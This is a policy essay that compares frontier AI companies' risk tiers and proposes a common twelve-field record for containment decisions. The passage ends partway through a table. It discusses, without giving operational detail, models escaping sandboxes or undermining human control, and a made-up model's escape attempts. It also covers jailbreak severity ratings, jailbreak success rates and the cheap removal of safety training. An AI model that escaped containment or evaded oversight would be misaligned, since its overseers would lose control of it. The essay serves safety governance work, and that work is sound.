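Two companies can use the same label for different requirements. Google's Security Level 2, now 2+, builds on RAND's SL2, which covers only opportunistic attacks. G42 also has a Security Level 2, but in the text that METR quotes, its goal is to make theft "highly unlikely" even by state-sponsored organisations. That would require at least SL4 on RAND's scale. Only the labels conflict, and using full names such as "G42 Level 2" and "RAND SL2" resolves this.

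Translation is easier where two schemes use different names for nearly the same danger, as with OpenAI's "AI self-improvement" and Amazon's "automated AI R&D". OpenAI defines a recursively self-improving model as one capable of "fully automated AI R&D", and Amazon's threshold is a model that can replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models.

Schemes also classify different things. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Google's nearest equivalent, an illustrative level for "instrumental reasoning", depends only on whether the model has enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control. If a company stopped using such a model for all sensitive work, the model could fall below Anthropic's threshold while staying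 at Google's level. This difference isn't a disagreement about risk, since both the model and its setting matter, but nobody can convert one rating into the other without knowing how the company uses the model. The same problem arises with China's official grades, which apply to applications, and with California's most extensive duties, which depend partly on the developer's revenue.

Differences in baseline partly reflect disagreement about whether a developer should answer for all the danger its model poses or only for what it adds. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline and so counts help that people could also get from a rival's open-weight model, while Microsoft uses a moving baseline and doesn't. A company can also combine the two approaches. The Frontier Model Forum found in 2025 that Anthropic compared a model's capabilities with a fixed 2023 baseline, but could reconsider the safeguards if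 a competitor crossed the same threshold without equivalent ones. A crosswalk would therefore have to record the baseline for the capability threshold separately from the baseline for the safeguards.

Laboratories differ in whether they test a model before or after adding safeguards. xAI's criterion for releasing a model is that it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model that knew every answer but refused 97% of the time would pass. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, so it could classify the same model as High. The two results are compatible, because xAI measures how much users can get from the model and OpenAI measures what someone who stole it could get, but neither result can be worked out from the other.

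The deepest disagreement is over what a developer should do once a model has a dangerous capability. OpenAI and Anthropic both regard a model that can fully automate AI research as extremely dangerous. OpenAI's framework classes such a model as Critical, which triggers a halt in development. Anthropic plans to research stronger security, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and publish risk reports, but it no longer promises to pause alone, because it thinks the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Translating one company's terms into the other's would not resolve their disagreement about whether a pause by one company reduces the risk.

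### When a crosswalk can work

Two schemes can be translated into each other without loss only if they distinguish the same models and rank them in the same order. Let *a*(*m*) and *b*(*m*) be the levels that the two schemes give to a model *m*. A table can convert the first scheme's levels into the second's only if any two models with the same *a* also have the same *b*. The table can convert levels back only if any two models with the same *b* also have the same *a*. The conversion preserves the ranking only if *a*(*m*) is higher than *a*(*n*) exactly when *b*(*m*) is higher than *b*(*n*).

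OpenAI dropped its Low and Medium levels in 2025. Leaving aside changes to the definitions, an old rating at either level can be converted to "below High", but "below High" can't be converted back to a specific old rating. METR notes that OpenAI had rated o1-preview Medium because it could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats. Under the present scheme, o1-preview would share a category with models that can't do that. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* argues that the dropped levels helped people to think about how dangerous different models were.

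Companies also add levels to their frameworks. In an April 2026 update to its framework announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced "Tracked Capability Levels" in certain domains, alongside its Critical Capability Levels. A crosswalk from March 2026 would have no category for them, so every entry needs a version number.

Some scales hardly separate their own levels. In METR's extracts, G42's Security Levels 3 and 4 both require security that can resist concerted theft attempts supported by state programmes. Level 3 covers more than Level 4, because it mentions algorithmic secrets as well as weights. The wording gives no basis for matching one level to RAND's SL4 and the other to SL5.

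Two schemes are harder to translate into one another when they rank models in different orders than when one lacks a level the other has. Suppose Scheme A puts a model in Tier 2 if it raises novices' chance of making a known weapon by at least 20 percentage points, while Scheme B does so if it cuts the time experts need to design a new weapon by at least half. If one model meets only the first threshold and another meets only the second, the two schemes could rank them in opposite orders.

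| | Rise in novices' success | Cut in experts' time | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 25 points | 10% | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Model Y | 5 points | 60% | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |

Scheme A ranks model X above model Y, and Scheme B ranks them in the opposite order, so a table that equates the two Tier 2s misclassifies both. No table fits X, Y and a third model that helps novices by 25 points and saves experts 60% of their time. X and Y fit only a table that equates Tier 2 in Scheme A with Tier 1 in Scheme B, but the third model is in Tier 2 under both schemes.

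Real schemes differ in this way. OpenAI's High concerns novices, while Anthropic's CB-2 concerns well-resourced teams that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Knowing a model's tier under one scheme isn't enough to work out its tier under the other. A reader could do so if companies published the underlying measurements, such as "25 points and 10%".

### A crosswalk of the main schemes

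Each row of the crosswalk below compares the schemes with one fixed reference point. "Equivalent" means the requirement is the same in substance. "Partly" means the scheme addresses the same danger but with a different person, baseline, target or attacker, or covers only some cases. "None" means the scheme has no stated level to compare. The Microsoft entries follow the text that METR quotes. The last column is the framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.

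| Reference point | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | EU Code | Shanghai and Concordia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biological trigger:** helps a novice make a known weapon (OpenAI's High) | Reference | Partly: CB-1 also requires deployment | Partly: depends on expected harm | Partly: High also requires delivery, with a moving baseline | None: signatories set the tier | Partly: red line names no person or baseline |
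| **Cyber trigger:** attacks many hardened systems unaided (OpenAI's Critical) | Reference | None: no cyber threshold | Partly: depends on expected harm | Partly: Critical concerns help to a person | None: signatories set the tier | Partly: has a red line for cyber offence |
| **Weight security:** stops crime syndicates and insiders (RAND's SL3) | None: High controls don't rank attackers | Partly: ASL-3 leaves out some insiders | Equivalent in aim: Level 3 | Equivalent in aim: High | Partly: similar attackers, strength not stated | None |
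| **Isolation:** limits on a running model's access, by tier | Partly: limits by stage and for named models | Partly: default sandbox for some cyber tests | None | None | Partly: covers self-exfiltration | None |

The only equivalent tiers are for weight security, where RAND had already written a scale that companies could borrow. Microsoft describes security against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats", which is very close to RAND's SL3, though the passage that METR quotes doesn't cite a RAND level. These matches are between aims and don't show that any company's defences would hold.

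Two tiers that match in one row of the table may still not be equivalent, because a tier combines a measure with the trigger for applying it. Microsoft applies roughly SL3 security to a model that is High in any tracked capability, including biology. Google recommends Level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research, but only Level 2+ for models that help with biological weapons. A model that gave a science graduate real help with a known pathogen could therefore get roughly SL3 protection at Microsoft and less at Google.

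A column for California or New York would have the same gaps in its triggers as the EU Code's. Comparing the tiers that two signatories have each submitted makes more sense than looking for an EU level.

Adding rows for manipulation and honesty to the table would produce more gaps. Google has a level for harmful manipulation, and the Code requires signatories to define tiers for it, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* and now deals with it partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning. xAI will release a model only if it is dishonest in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. None of the other schemes in the table has a comparable threshold for honesty.

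### Two models under other companies' rules

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5, launched in September 2026, had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The CB-1 judgement nearly settles whether OpenAI would rate the model High. If Opus 5.5 significantly helps people with basic training to make and deploy a weapon, beyond what they could have managed with the resources of 2023, then it also helps them more than the tools of 2021 did. This inference could fail in two cases. CB-1 also covers help with obtaining a weapon rather than making one. And if Anthropic classified the model as a precaution because it couldn't rule CB-1 out, OpenAI would still need evidence that the help was real. A trial in which novices attempted harmless stand-in tasks, some with the unrestricted model and some with only the tools of 2021, would answer the question directly.

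Much less follows from the second judgement. A model reaches CB-2 only if it can stand in for a world-leading specialist at every stage, from designing an agent to spreading it, and the resulting weapon could do harm comparable to Covid-19 or worse. A model could therefore meet either of OpenAI's tests for Critical, by helping an expert or by running the equipment itself, and still fall short of CB-2. To rule out Critical, testers would have to study experts working with Opus 5.5 and, separately, connect the model to laboratory equipment and have it attempt a harmless substitute task.

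Microsoft's scheme would require different tests. Its baseline includes open-weight models, so the control group should have the best of those rather than the tools of 2021. The tests would also need a group without scientific training, because a model that significantly helps such people would be rated Critical rather than High. Google's scheme would require estimates of how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm they would do, and the published ratings don't include either figure.

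Anthropic's current thresholds cover misaligned systems, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological (CB) weapons work, but not cyber attacks. Neither CB rating shows how good Opus 5.5 is at hacking, so placing the model on OpenAI's cyber scale would require its results against hardened targets.

OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber attack and published fairly detailed evidence, but most other schemes require facts that this evidence doesn't include.

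| Scheme and threshold | What Astra's published results show | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Nothing that bears on a tier, since there is no cyber threshold | A threshold |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | The model can break into well-defended software | An estimate of the added harm, including the number of likely attackers |
| Microsoft, Critical | It succeeded against hardened targets in expert-led assessments | Trials with low-skilled people, or a test of new attack strategies, compared with tools now available |
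| Meta, second cyber outcome | It found and used unknown flaws in popular software | Whether expert teams would need a month or more to do the same, and how the cost or speed compares |
| Magic, cyber offence | The same | Whether it makes finding such flaws at least ten times cheaper for an expert |

Filling several of these gaps would take few resources. Expert teams could look for the two flaws that Astra found in Chrome's JavaScript software, without being told where they are, and record how long the search took. That would help in applying Meta's threshold and, if they also recorded the cost, Magic's. It would not answer Google's question, which concerns the attackers as well as the model.

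Timing also matters. OpenAI at first said only that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra, so a crosswalk in August 2026 needed to record "Critical not ruled out". Recording "Critical" would have presented a possibility as a finding, and recording "High" would have omitted that possibility.

### What SaferAI's scores measure

One alternative to translating the schemes is to score every company on the same criteria. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria into risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance, each worth a quarter of the total. A company gets between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with vague promises scoring lower than firm ones. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

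Two of the scores concern containment. The first covers the containment measures, with 60% of the weight on how precisely the company defines them and 40% on proof that they are sufficient. Amazon got 90% for precision and 50% for proof, for a weighted score of 74%. The second covers whether the company states how strong its security must be at each capability threshold.

| Company | Containment measures | Security targets |
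|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 49% | 25% |
| Anthropic | 40% | 30% |
| OpenAI | 40% | 5% |
| G42 | 34% | 45% |
| NVIDIA | 30% | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | 25% | 63% |
| Cohere | 19% | 13% |
| Meta | 10% | 38% |
| Magic | 6% | 25% |
| Naver | 0% | 5% |
| xAI | 0% | 13% |

A single score would hide an important difference between Amazon and Google. Amazon describes its controls in nearly three pages, down to the encryption standards, but is less clear about what they must achieve. Google ties each threshold to a RAND-style level but gives less detail about its controls. Averaging each company's two scores gives Amazon about 50% and Google 44%, which makes them look similar even though they have opposite gaps. A regulator should ask Amazon for a clearer target and Google for more detail, but couldn't tell this from the averages.

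Containment has little effect on the overall scores. Risk treatment is a quarter of the total, and containment measures make up 35% of one half of risk treatment, or about 4.4% of the final score. If xAI had scored 100% for containment measures instead of 0%, its overall score would have risen from 16% to about 20%.

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they assessed only explicit commitments in the frameworks, while other assessments also consider things like safety research and reports on particular models. Neither ranking is necessarily wrong, but someone who saw only one could easily mistake it for a ranking of how safe the companies are.

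Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring documents has limits. A company with excellent security will score badly if its policy is short, and a company can score well while breaking its promises. xAI, for instance, released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing test results. The criteria mostly check whether a company describes a process, not whether the process works, so a company can earn credit for a threshold that is far too high. The scores also involve judgement, though the researchers published their reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion.

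There are two more reasons to be cautious about these scores. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third overall and got the highest mark, 90%, for describing its security targets in words. The Anthropic score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced. Amazon's 74% is therefore good evidence that Amazon explains its controls better than the others did, but only weak evidence that its model weights are harder to steal.

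### The case for convergence and the case against

Some companies' rules already depend on translation. OpenAI has to place a competitor's model on its own scale before it can relax its safeguards in response to that model's release. Google's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Anthropic will follow its industry-wide recommendations in certain cases if it is confident that relevant competitors are doing the same. Without a common measure, each company can interpret its competitors' levels however suits it. Stelling and colleagues warn that rules that measure risk relative to competitors could let standards weaken everywhere at once.

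Separate schemes also create extra work. OpenAI wrote a second framework for Californian and European rules. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its policy for harms such as existential threats, and deals with California's much broader definition of the term in separate documents. Anthropic wants countries to harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, "to avoid a race to the bottom".

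Companies could also improve by copying one another. One that adopted the best practice among the twelve on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. At least one frontier developer already follows each of these practices, so it is hard to argue that they are all impractical.

The main argument against convergence is that nobody knows enough yet to choose the right standard. This is why Anthropic now asks developers to make a strong argument about safety rather than comply with a fixed level, though it accepts that they may disagree about what counts as a good argument. If the industry had fixed its tiers in 2023, it would have copied Anthropic's assumption that an ASL-3 model was unlikely to escape even simple security, which would have been a poor basis for the tests of 2026.

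Common tiers could also give every company the same blind spots. Almost all the frameworks scored zero for finding kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet. Google now watches for manipulation and OpenAI studies sandbagging, so one company may notice what another has missed. If all the companies tracked the same three dangers in the same way, they could take longer to notice any others.

A common standard might also settle at a low level. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. That would stop a company from falling below the baseline, but it wouldn't make the baseline adequate.

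These objections are much stronger against fixing where a threshold lies or which safeguards it requires than against agreeing on how to describe a result. OpenAI and Microsoft could both report who received help from a model, what they compared it with and whether its refusals were switched on, and still disagree about whether the result puts the model in the High tier.

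## What a shared definition would have to specify

Several groups have proposed a common scale for frontier AI since 2025. They mostly discuss what the levels should measure and who should set them. But two evaluators will assign a model the same level only if they also agree on which version to test, how hard to test it and whether to leave its safeguards on.

### Tiers based on expected harm

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society to work towards a standard for risk tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines a tier as a category of expected harm that fixes in advance which safeguards apply. In one of its examples, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. For a minor harm, those figures might be 85% and 95%.

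Expected harm puts different dangers on one scale, so a regulator could add up the risk from several companies' models. It also measures how much a safeguard reduces risk. But small differences between estimates can change a model's tier.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a regulator calls a model acceptable below 1 expected death a year, risky from 1 to 10, dangerous from 10 to 100, and unacceptable above 100. An analyst multiplies three numbers, also invented, to estimate how many deaths a model would add through biological weapons.

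| Estimate | Attempted attacks a year | Rise in each attack's chance of success | Deaths per successful attack | Expected extra deaths a year | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.67 | 0.33 percentage points | 333 | 0.7 | Acceptable |
| Central | 2 | 1 percentage point | 1,000 | 20 | Dangerous |
| High | 6 | 3 percentage points | 3,000 | 540 | Unacceptable |

Each low figure is a third of the central figure, and each high figure is three times the central figure. This range is modest, given that nobody knows how many groups will attempt a biological attack next year, yet the results still run from the lowest tier to the highest.

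The three estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If their errors are independent and log-normal, and each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three, the product has a 90% chance of lying between about 3 and 134 deaths, which still covers three of the four tiers. A company could get a lower tier by cutting each central estimate by 30%, which reduces the product from 20 deaths to about 7.

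Caputo and colleagues recommend safety buffers so that borderline models aren't placed in tiers that are too low. The buffer would grow with the measurement error and the seriousness of the tier. If the regulator used the top of the 90% range, the model in the example would be unacceptable. When estimates are this uncertain, the choice of buffer can matter as much as the test results.

They also accept that some risks don't suit numbers. They think numbers suit cybersecurity best, because organisations already report attacks, and find loss of control much harder to quantify. Where numbers don't work, a risk manager would describe harmful scenarios and raise the tier as parts of them came true, or use capability thresholds if scenarios didn't work either. But waiting for part of a scenario to happen is a poor trigger for containment, because a developer can't recover stolen weights.

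Expected harm is also a circular trigger for containment if safeguards can move a model into a lower tier, as Caputo and colleagues allow. Suppose refusals and classifiers cut the expected deaths in the example from 20 to 2, which lowers the model from dangerous to risky. If there is a 50% chance that someone steals the weights and restores the full danger, the expected figure rises to 11 and the model is dangerous again. The tier is supposed to determine how well the developer protects the weights, so it should not depend on the protection already in place. Grading the model before safeguards avoids this problem.

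Caputo and colleagues' advice on timing fits containment better. A developer would forecast a model's capabilities before training and protect the weights from the start. It would then reassess the model during training, after training, and after release if circumstances changed, for example if someone discovered a new way around its safeguards. They also suggest that regulators might require strong weight security whatever it costs, while letting companies choose the cheapest mix of other measures.

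### Levels set by government

In November 2026, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy document, proposed that the American government set hazard levels and the safeguards that each level requires. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence, national security and health agencies would do this jointly. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months, along with a plan to implement them.

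The proposal is based on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check whether the safeguards matched each model's risk and protected it from theft and misuse. This would be a real containment tier, with a level set by the government, required measures and examiners to check them, but the levels don't exist yet.

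A hazard level for an AI model has to record how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities, including which tools they used and how many attempts they allowed. Better tools or more attempts can raise a model's measured ability without any change to its weights. This limits the comparison with nuclear material, because the amount of plutonium an inspector measures in a building doesn't grow when someone finds a better way to use it.

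Six months is also very short. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected in June to another federal proposal because its main requirements relied on things nobody had built yet, including evaluation methods, ways to measure loss of control and self-improvement, and a supply of certified assessors. The Institute expected that work to take years. Agencies might describe the hazard levels in six months, but they would struggle to produce reliable tests for them.

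Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a broader plan on 7 October. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the plan would have NIST develop risk-based standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test models continuously, and independent auditors would verify the safeguards before release. Cantwell wants the plan's six principles to guide both legislation and executive action, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026).

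Cantwell lists agents escaping secure testing environments as a separate danger from loss of human control. That would give NIST a clear reason to write standards for sandboxes, which most companies neglect in their tiers. But "risk-based" standards don't have to use graded levels, and NIST could write one set of requirements for every covered model. Her plan matters more since the midterm elections because she could chair the committee again when Democrats take over Congress.

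Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), on 30 November. It has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the company, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and "pacing the frontier". According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the last would set safety and security standards that rise with a model's capability. Authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model that had reached a capability level without meeting the standard for it.

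That outlines a containment tier, with a trigger, a requirement and a consequence, but Amodei leaves others to set the levels and standards. His speed limit would also restrict what a company may use a model for. After a large jump in capability, the company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which staff can still use the model for safety and security research. It has also begun to require that its most sensitive models be trained and run on clusters with tightly restricted access.

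Anthropic's draft bill, which it had shared with members of Congress by early November, has a much narrower consequence. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable, close, and large enough to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or the model's escape, and the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge for an order.

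Suppose a company kept a model with exceptional hacking ability on a badly protected server. Under Amodei's outline, officials could act because the company had missed the security standard, whereas the draft bill would require them to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was close. Common Dreams (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI welcomed many of Amodei's proposals but said people should judge Anthropic by what it lobbies for.

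### Tiers of access

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) assigns AI systems to tiers by who may use them. The first tier, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. The second, for research and development, requires users to register and has tighter controls for more capable models. The third is for models at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations may use these models, all use is logged, and nobody may publish the weights.

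This is mostly a scheme for deployment, but its rule for choosing a tier would work for containment too. An assessor grades the system separately on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The highest grade decides:

*tier* = max(*capability*, *autonomy*, *field*, *use and safety*)

Because the highest grade sets the tier, a model with grades of 1, 3, 1 and 1 is in Tier 3, although its average is 1.5. This stops a good result in one area from hiding a dangerous one in another. But the tier doesn't show which area caused it, so a shared record should keep the separate grades. A model in Tier 3 because it acts for long periods without supervision mainly needs isolation, while one there because of its biological knowledge mainly needs protection from theft.

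Toh and Jain would also put a model in the next tier up if the developer hadn't yet shown that the model's safeguards worked. They recommend that independent bodies set the criteria and certify each placement. They point out that an evaluation of one model doesn't carry over to modified versions. In one case they cite, researchers undid the safety training of a Llama 2 chat model for less than $200 of computing power.

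### A scale that companies are drafting themselves

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum released a first version of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers methods of getting past a model's cybersecurity safeguards. Kumari's *Explained* says the framework is meant to provide a common way to measure their severity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, it resembles CVSS, an established rating system for software flaws. Assessors score each jailbreak from zero to three on four components.

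| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | The model attacks about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
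| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two scores measure likelihood. The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, with capability gain acting as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. Suppose one jailbreak scores 0 for gain and 3 on each of the other scores, while another scores 3 for gain and 2, 2 and 1 on the others. A sum would rank the first higher, by 9 points to 8, although it gives an attacker nothing new. Limiting the other scores by capability gain prevents this.

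Containment tiers need a similar rule. Excellent network isolation shouldn't make up for letting any employee copy the weights, because each measure protects against a different failure.

The Forum's baseline moves as models improve, so a rating of zero in 2026 won't mean the same as a rating of zero in 2028. A moving baseline suits a team deciding which flaw to patch this week, but anyone comparing ratings over time would need to know the date of each one.

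The framework is still a consultation draft, open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises people not to rely on it in the meantime. Even so, the draft shows that competing companies can write a common scale, at least for a narrow problem. Agreement was probably easier because a jailbreak rating helps a company set priorities and doesn't by itself stop a release, as a containment tier can.

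### Twelve fields

A shared definition could leave the number of levels and their boundaries to whoever has the authority to set them, but require a record with the same twelve fields for every decision about a tier.

| Field | What the record has to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Object and version | The exact checkpoint, its tools, and whether the record covers modified versions | People use a result for one model as evidence about a retrained one |
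| Hazard | One kind of harm, and how severe it must be to count | A low rating for biology seems to cover hacking too |
| Trigger and baseline | The ability in question, who gets help, and the dated tools used for comparison | Companies use one word for different abilities, or a moving baseline hides a steady rise in danger |
| Testing effort | The number of attempts, time, computing power, and any extra tools or training | A developer gets a lower tier by testing less |
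| Safeguards on or off | Which refusals, classifiers and other limits were active | A dangerous model looks harmless because it refuses to answer |
| Attacker withstood | The strongest thief the security should stop, with the date of the assessment | "Strong security" could refer to a lone hacker or an intelligence service |
| Isolation by dimension | Separate settings for tools, host and network | A good overall grade hides an open internet connection |
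| Stage of development | Training, testing, internal use or release | A model runs for months before any rule applies to it |
| Evidence and assessor | The results, who produced them and who paid | A company's opinion looks the same as an independent finding |
| Certainty | Reached, not ruled out, or ruled out | Readers treat a precaution as a finding, or a doubt as a pass |
| Expiry | An end date and the changes that cancel the record sooner | A pass stays in use after the model has improved |
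| Consequence | What the developer must do, and by when, if a measure is missing | The company decides afterwards what the tier required |

American lawmakers already have common figures for the severity of the hazard. A July draft of *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) uses the same thresholds for catastrophic risk as California and New York. Companies could use those thresholds in the shared record and keep their own higher ones for other purposes.

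An unstated trigger is a problem for governments as well as companies. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) claimed that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". If that is right, developers can't tell what would get a model approved, and outsiders can't check whether officials treat companies alike.

The number of attempts a test allows can greatly change what its result means. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often jailbreaks defeat a model's safeguards in one attempt. For chemical weapons, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4%. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once. Readers can make this calculation because Gray Swan states the number of attempts, but a company that reported only "1.4%" would give them a false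 sense of safety.

The fields for certainty and consequence depend on each other. If a developer may ignore dangers it has neither confirmed nor ruled out, it has a reason to stop testing early. The record should therefore specify what the developer must do while that uncertainty remains.

### A sample record

The record below is for an imaginary model, Larch-2, whose developer is testing how well it can attack computer systems.

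| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Object and version | Larch-2, checkpoint of 3 March 2027, with version 1.4 of its agent software; modified versions need their own record |
| Hazard | Cyber attack that could cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Trigger and baseline | Breaks into at least 3 of 10 hardened systems through unknown flaws, without human help; public hacking tools of January 2025 broke into none |
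| Testing effort | 50 attempts on each system, up to 20 million tokens per attempt, after two weeks of expert work on the model's tools |
| Safeguards on or off | Off: testers removed the refusals by further training and disabled the classifiers |
| Attacker withstood | RAND's SL3, assessed in February 2027: ten professionals with $1 million failed to steal the weights in four months, even with an ordinary employee's login |
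| Isolation by dimension | Tools: full command line. Host: virtual machine. Network: simulated targets only. The same checkpoint failed to escape in 2,000 attempts |
| Stage of development | Testing before release; doesn't cover internal use or release |
| Evidence and assessor | Full logs, held by the regulator; one independent firm tested the model and another tested the security, and the regulator paid both |
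| Certainty | Not ruled out: the model broke into two systems and came close with a third |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or sooner if the developer trains the model further, gives it new tools or changes the sandbox |
| Consequence | Tier 3 applies as a precaution. Testing may continue in this sandbox, but staff may not use the model for other work until its weights have SL4 protection. If the security or the sandbox fails, the developer must shut the model down within an hour and inform the regulator |

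Another authority could read the same record and reach a different decision without having to guess what the first authority meant by Tier 3. If its threshold were two systems out of ten, it would enter "reached" under certainty and perhaps require SL4 immediately.

Although none of the 2,000 escape attempts succeeded, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 0.15% per attempt, at 95% confidence. That rate might be acceptable in a sandbox with another barrier around it, but it would be far too high for a model connected to the company's own systems. If the developer resumed training on 15 April, the record would lapse that day, nearly eleven weeks early.

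Larch-2 would need another record for biology, and others for internal use and release. A developer that tracks four hazards across three stages could have twelve records for each version, although many of the security entries would be identical. If the records required different levels of protection, the developer could apply Toh and Jain's rule and follow the strictest.

### Objections to a common scale

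A fixed threshold that seems high one year can cover every new model the next. Tests also become outdated. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful.

This is a good reason to keep numbers out of statutes. An agency could update the thresholds each year while the fields stayed the same, and old records would remain readable because each one states its own trigger and baseline. The list of fields might also need to change, but adding a field is much easier than redrawing every level. For instance, if developers begin to run thousands of cooperating copies of a model, a record should state how many copies ran and whether they could communicate.

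*A common scale may settle at the lowest standard.* Companies that negotiate a scale together will be reluctant to accept one that some of them fail. Congress could cause the same problem by replacing stronger state laws with a weak federal standard. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for binding, government-written standards that states could exceed. Amodei also wants states to be able to set stricter standards, although Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues for a single federal statute that overrides state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing.

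A shared record weakens Londono's argument but doesn't defeat it. Much of the cost of a patchwork comes from repeating tests and rewriting documents, and a company could avoid most of that by sending every state the same record, though it would still face different decisions about the same model.

The minimum level doesn't have to match the weakest company's practice. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports large differences between four frontier models' safeguards, which the research group FAR.AI tested under identical conditions. FAR.AI then proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that developers already use. Companies can't easily call such a standard impossible, though they may say it costs too much. FAR.AI's standard covers deployment safeguards, but a group with access to the companies' security records could do the same for containment.

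*Published detail may help attackers.* It could show a thief which network services a sandbox can reach, or which test of the weights' security came closest to succeeding. Most of the record is harmless to publish, so the public could see the version, hazard, trigger, testing effort, certainty and expiry, while only the regulator and the assessors saw the logs and the exact configuration. For Larch-2, the public record could state "SL3" and "simulated targets only" without describing the machines.

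Publishing a low security level is riskier, because it shows thieves where security is weak. The regulator could keep a shortfall secret for a fixed period while the developer repairs it, then publish it. Without a deadline, developers could use secrecy to hide poor security indefinitely.

Two governments could agree on the wording of a definition and use identical forms, yet one might accept a danger that the other would ban. METR (2025) has published a template for safety frameworks that includes a section on risk tiers. METR warns that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels, so a company could fill in every section and still build something too dangerous.

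A shared definition should record the measurement separately from the decision. The entry for certainty would give the test results, and the entry for consequence would give the risk somebody chose to accept, so a disagreement between two authorities would be visible in the consequence entry. Caputo and colleagues think that governments and public deliberation should settle how much risk is acceptable. A common form can't settle that question, but it would give the public something specific to debate.

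Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams, criticize Amodei's outline. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so regulating models one by one could let companies continue dangerous work "with a stamp of approval".

If they are right, even a complete and precise record could cover the wrong things. An assessor could honestly enter "not ruled out" for almost every serious hazard, so the tier would depend on who bears the burden of proof. Developers would have to stop often if they had to rule out a danger before proceeding, but rarely if regulators had to show that the danger was real, as Anthropic's draft bill would require.

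## Mutual recognition and its precedents

Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts another's finding that a model or company meets a requirement, without repeating the assessment. Governments don't appear to have such an arrangement for frontier AI containment. They have more experience in biosafety, where countries share a vocabulary but approve laboratories separately, and in IT security, where they accept some of one another's certificates.

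People often talk about harmonising AI rules as if it were a single task, but it involves four steps with different benefits and costs.

| Step | What two authorities agree on | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
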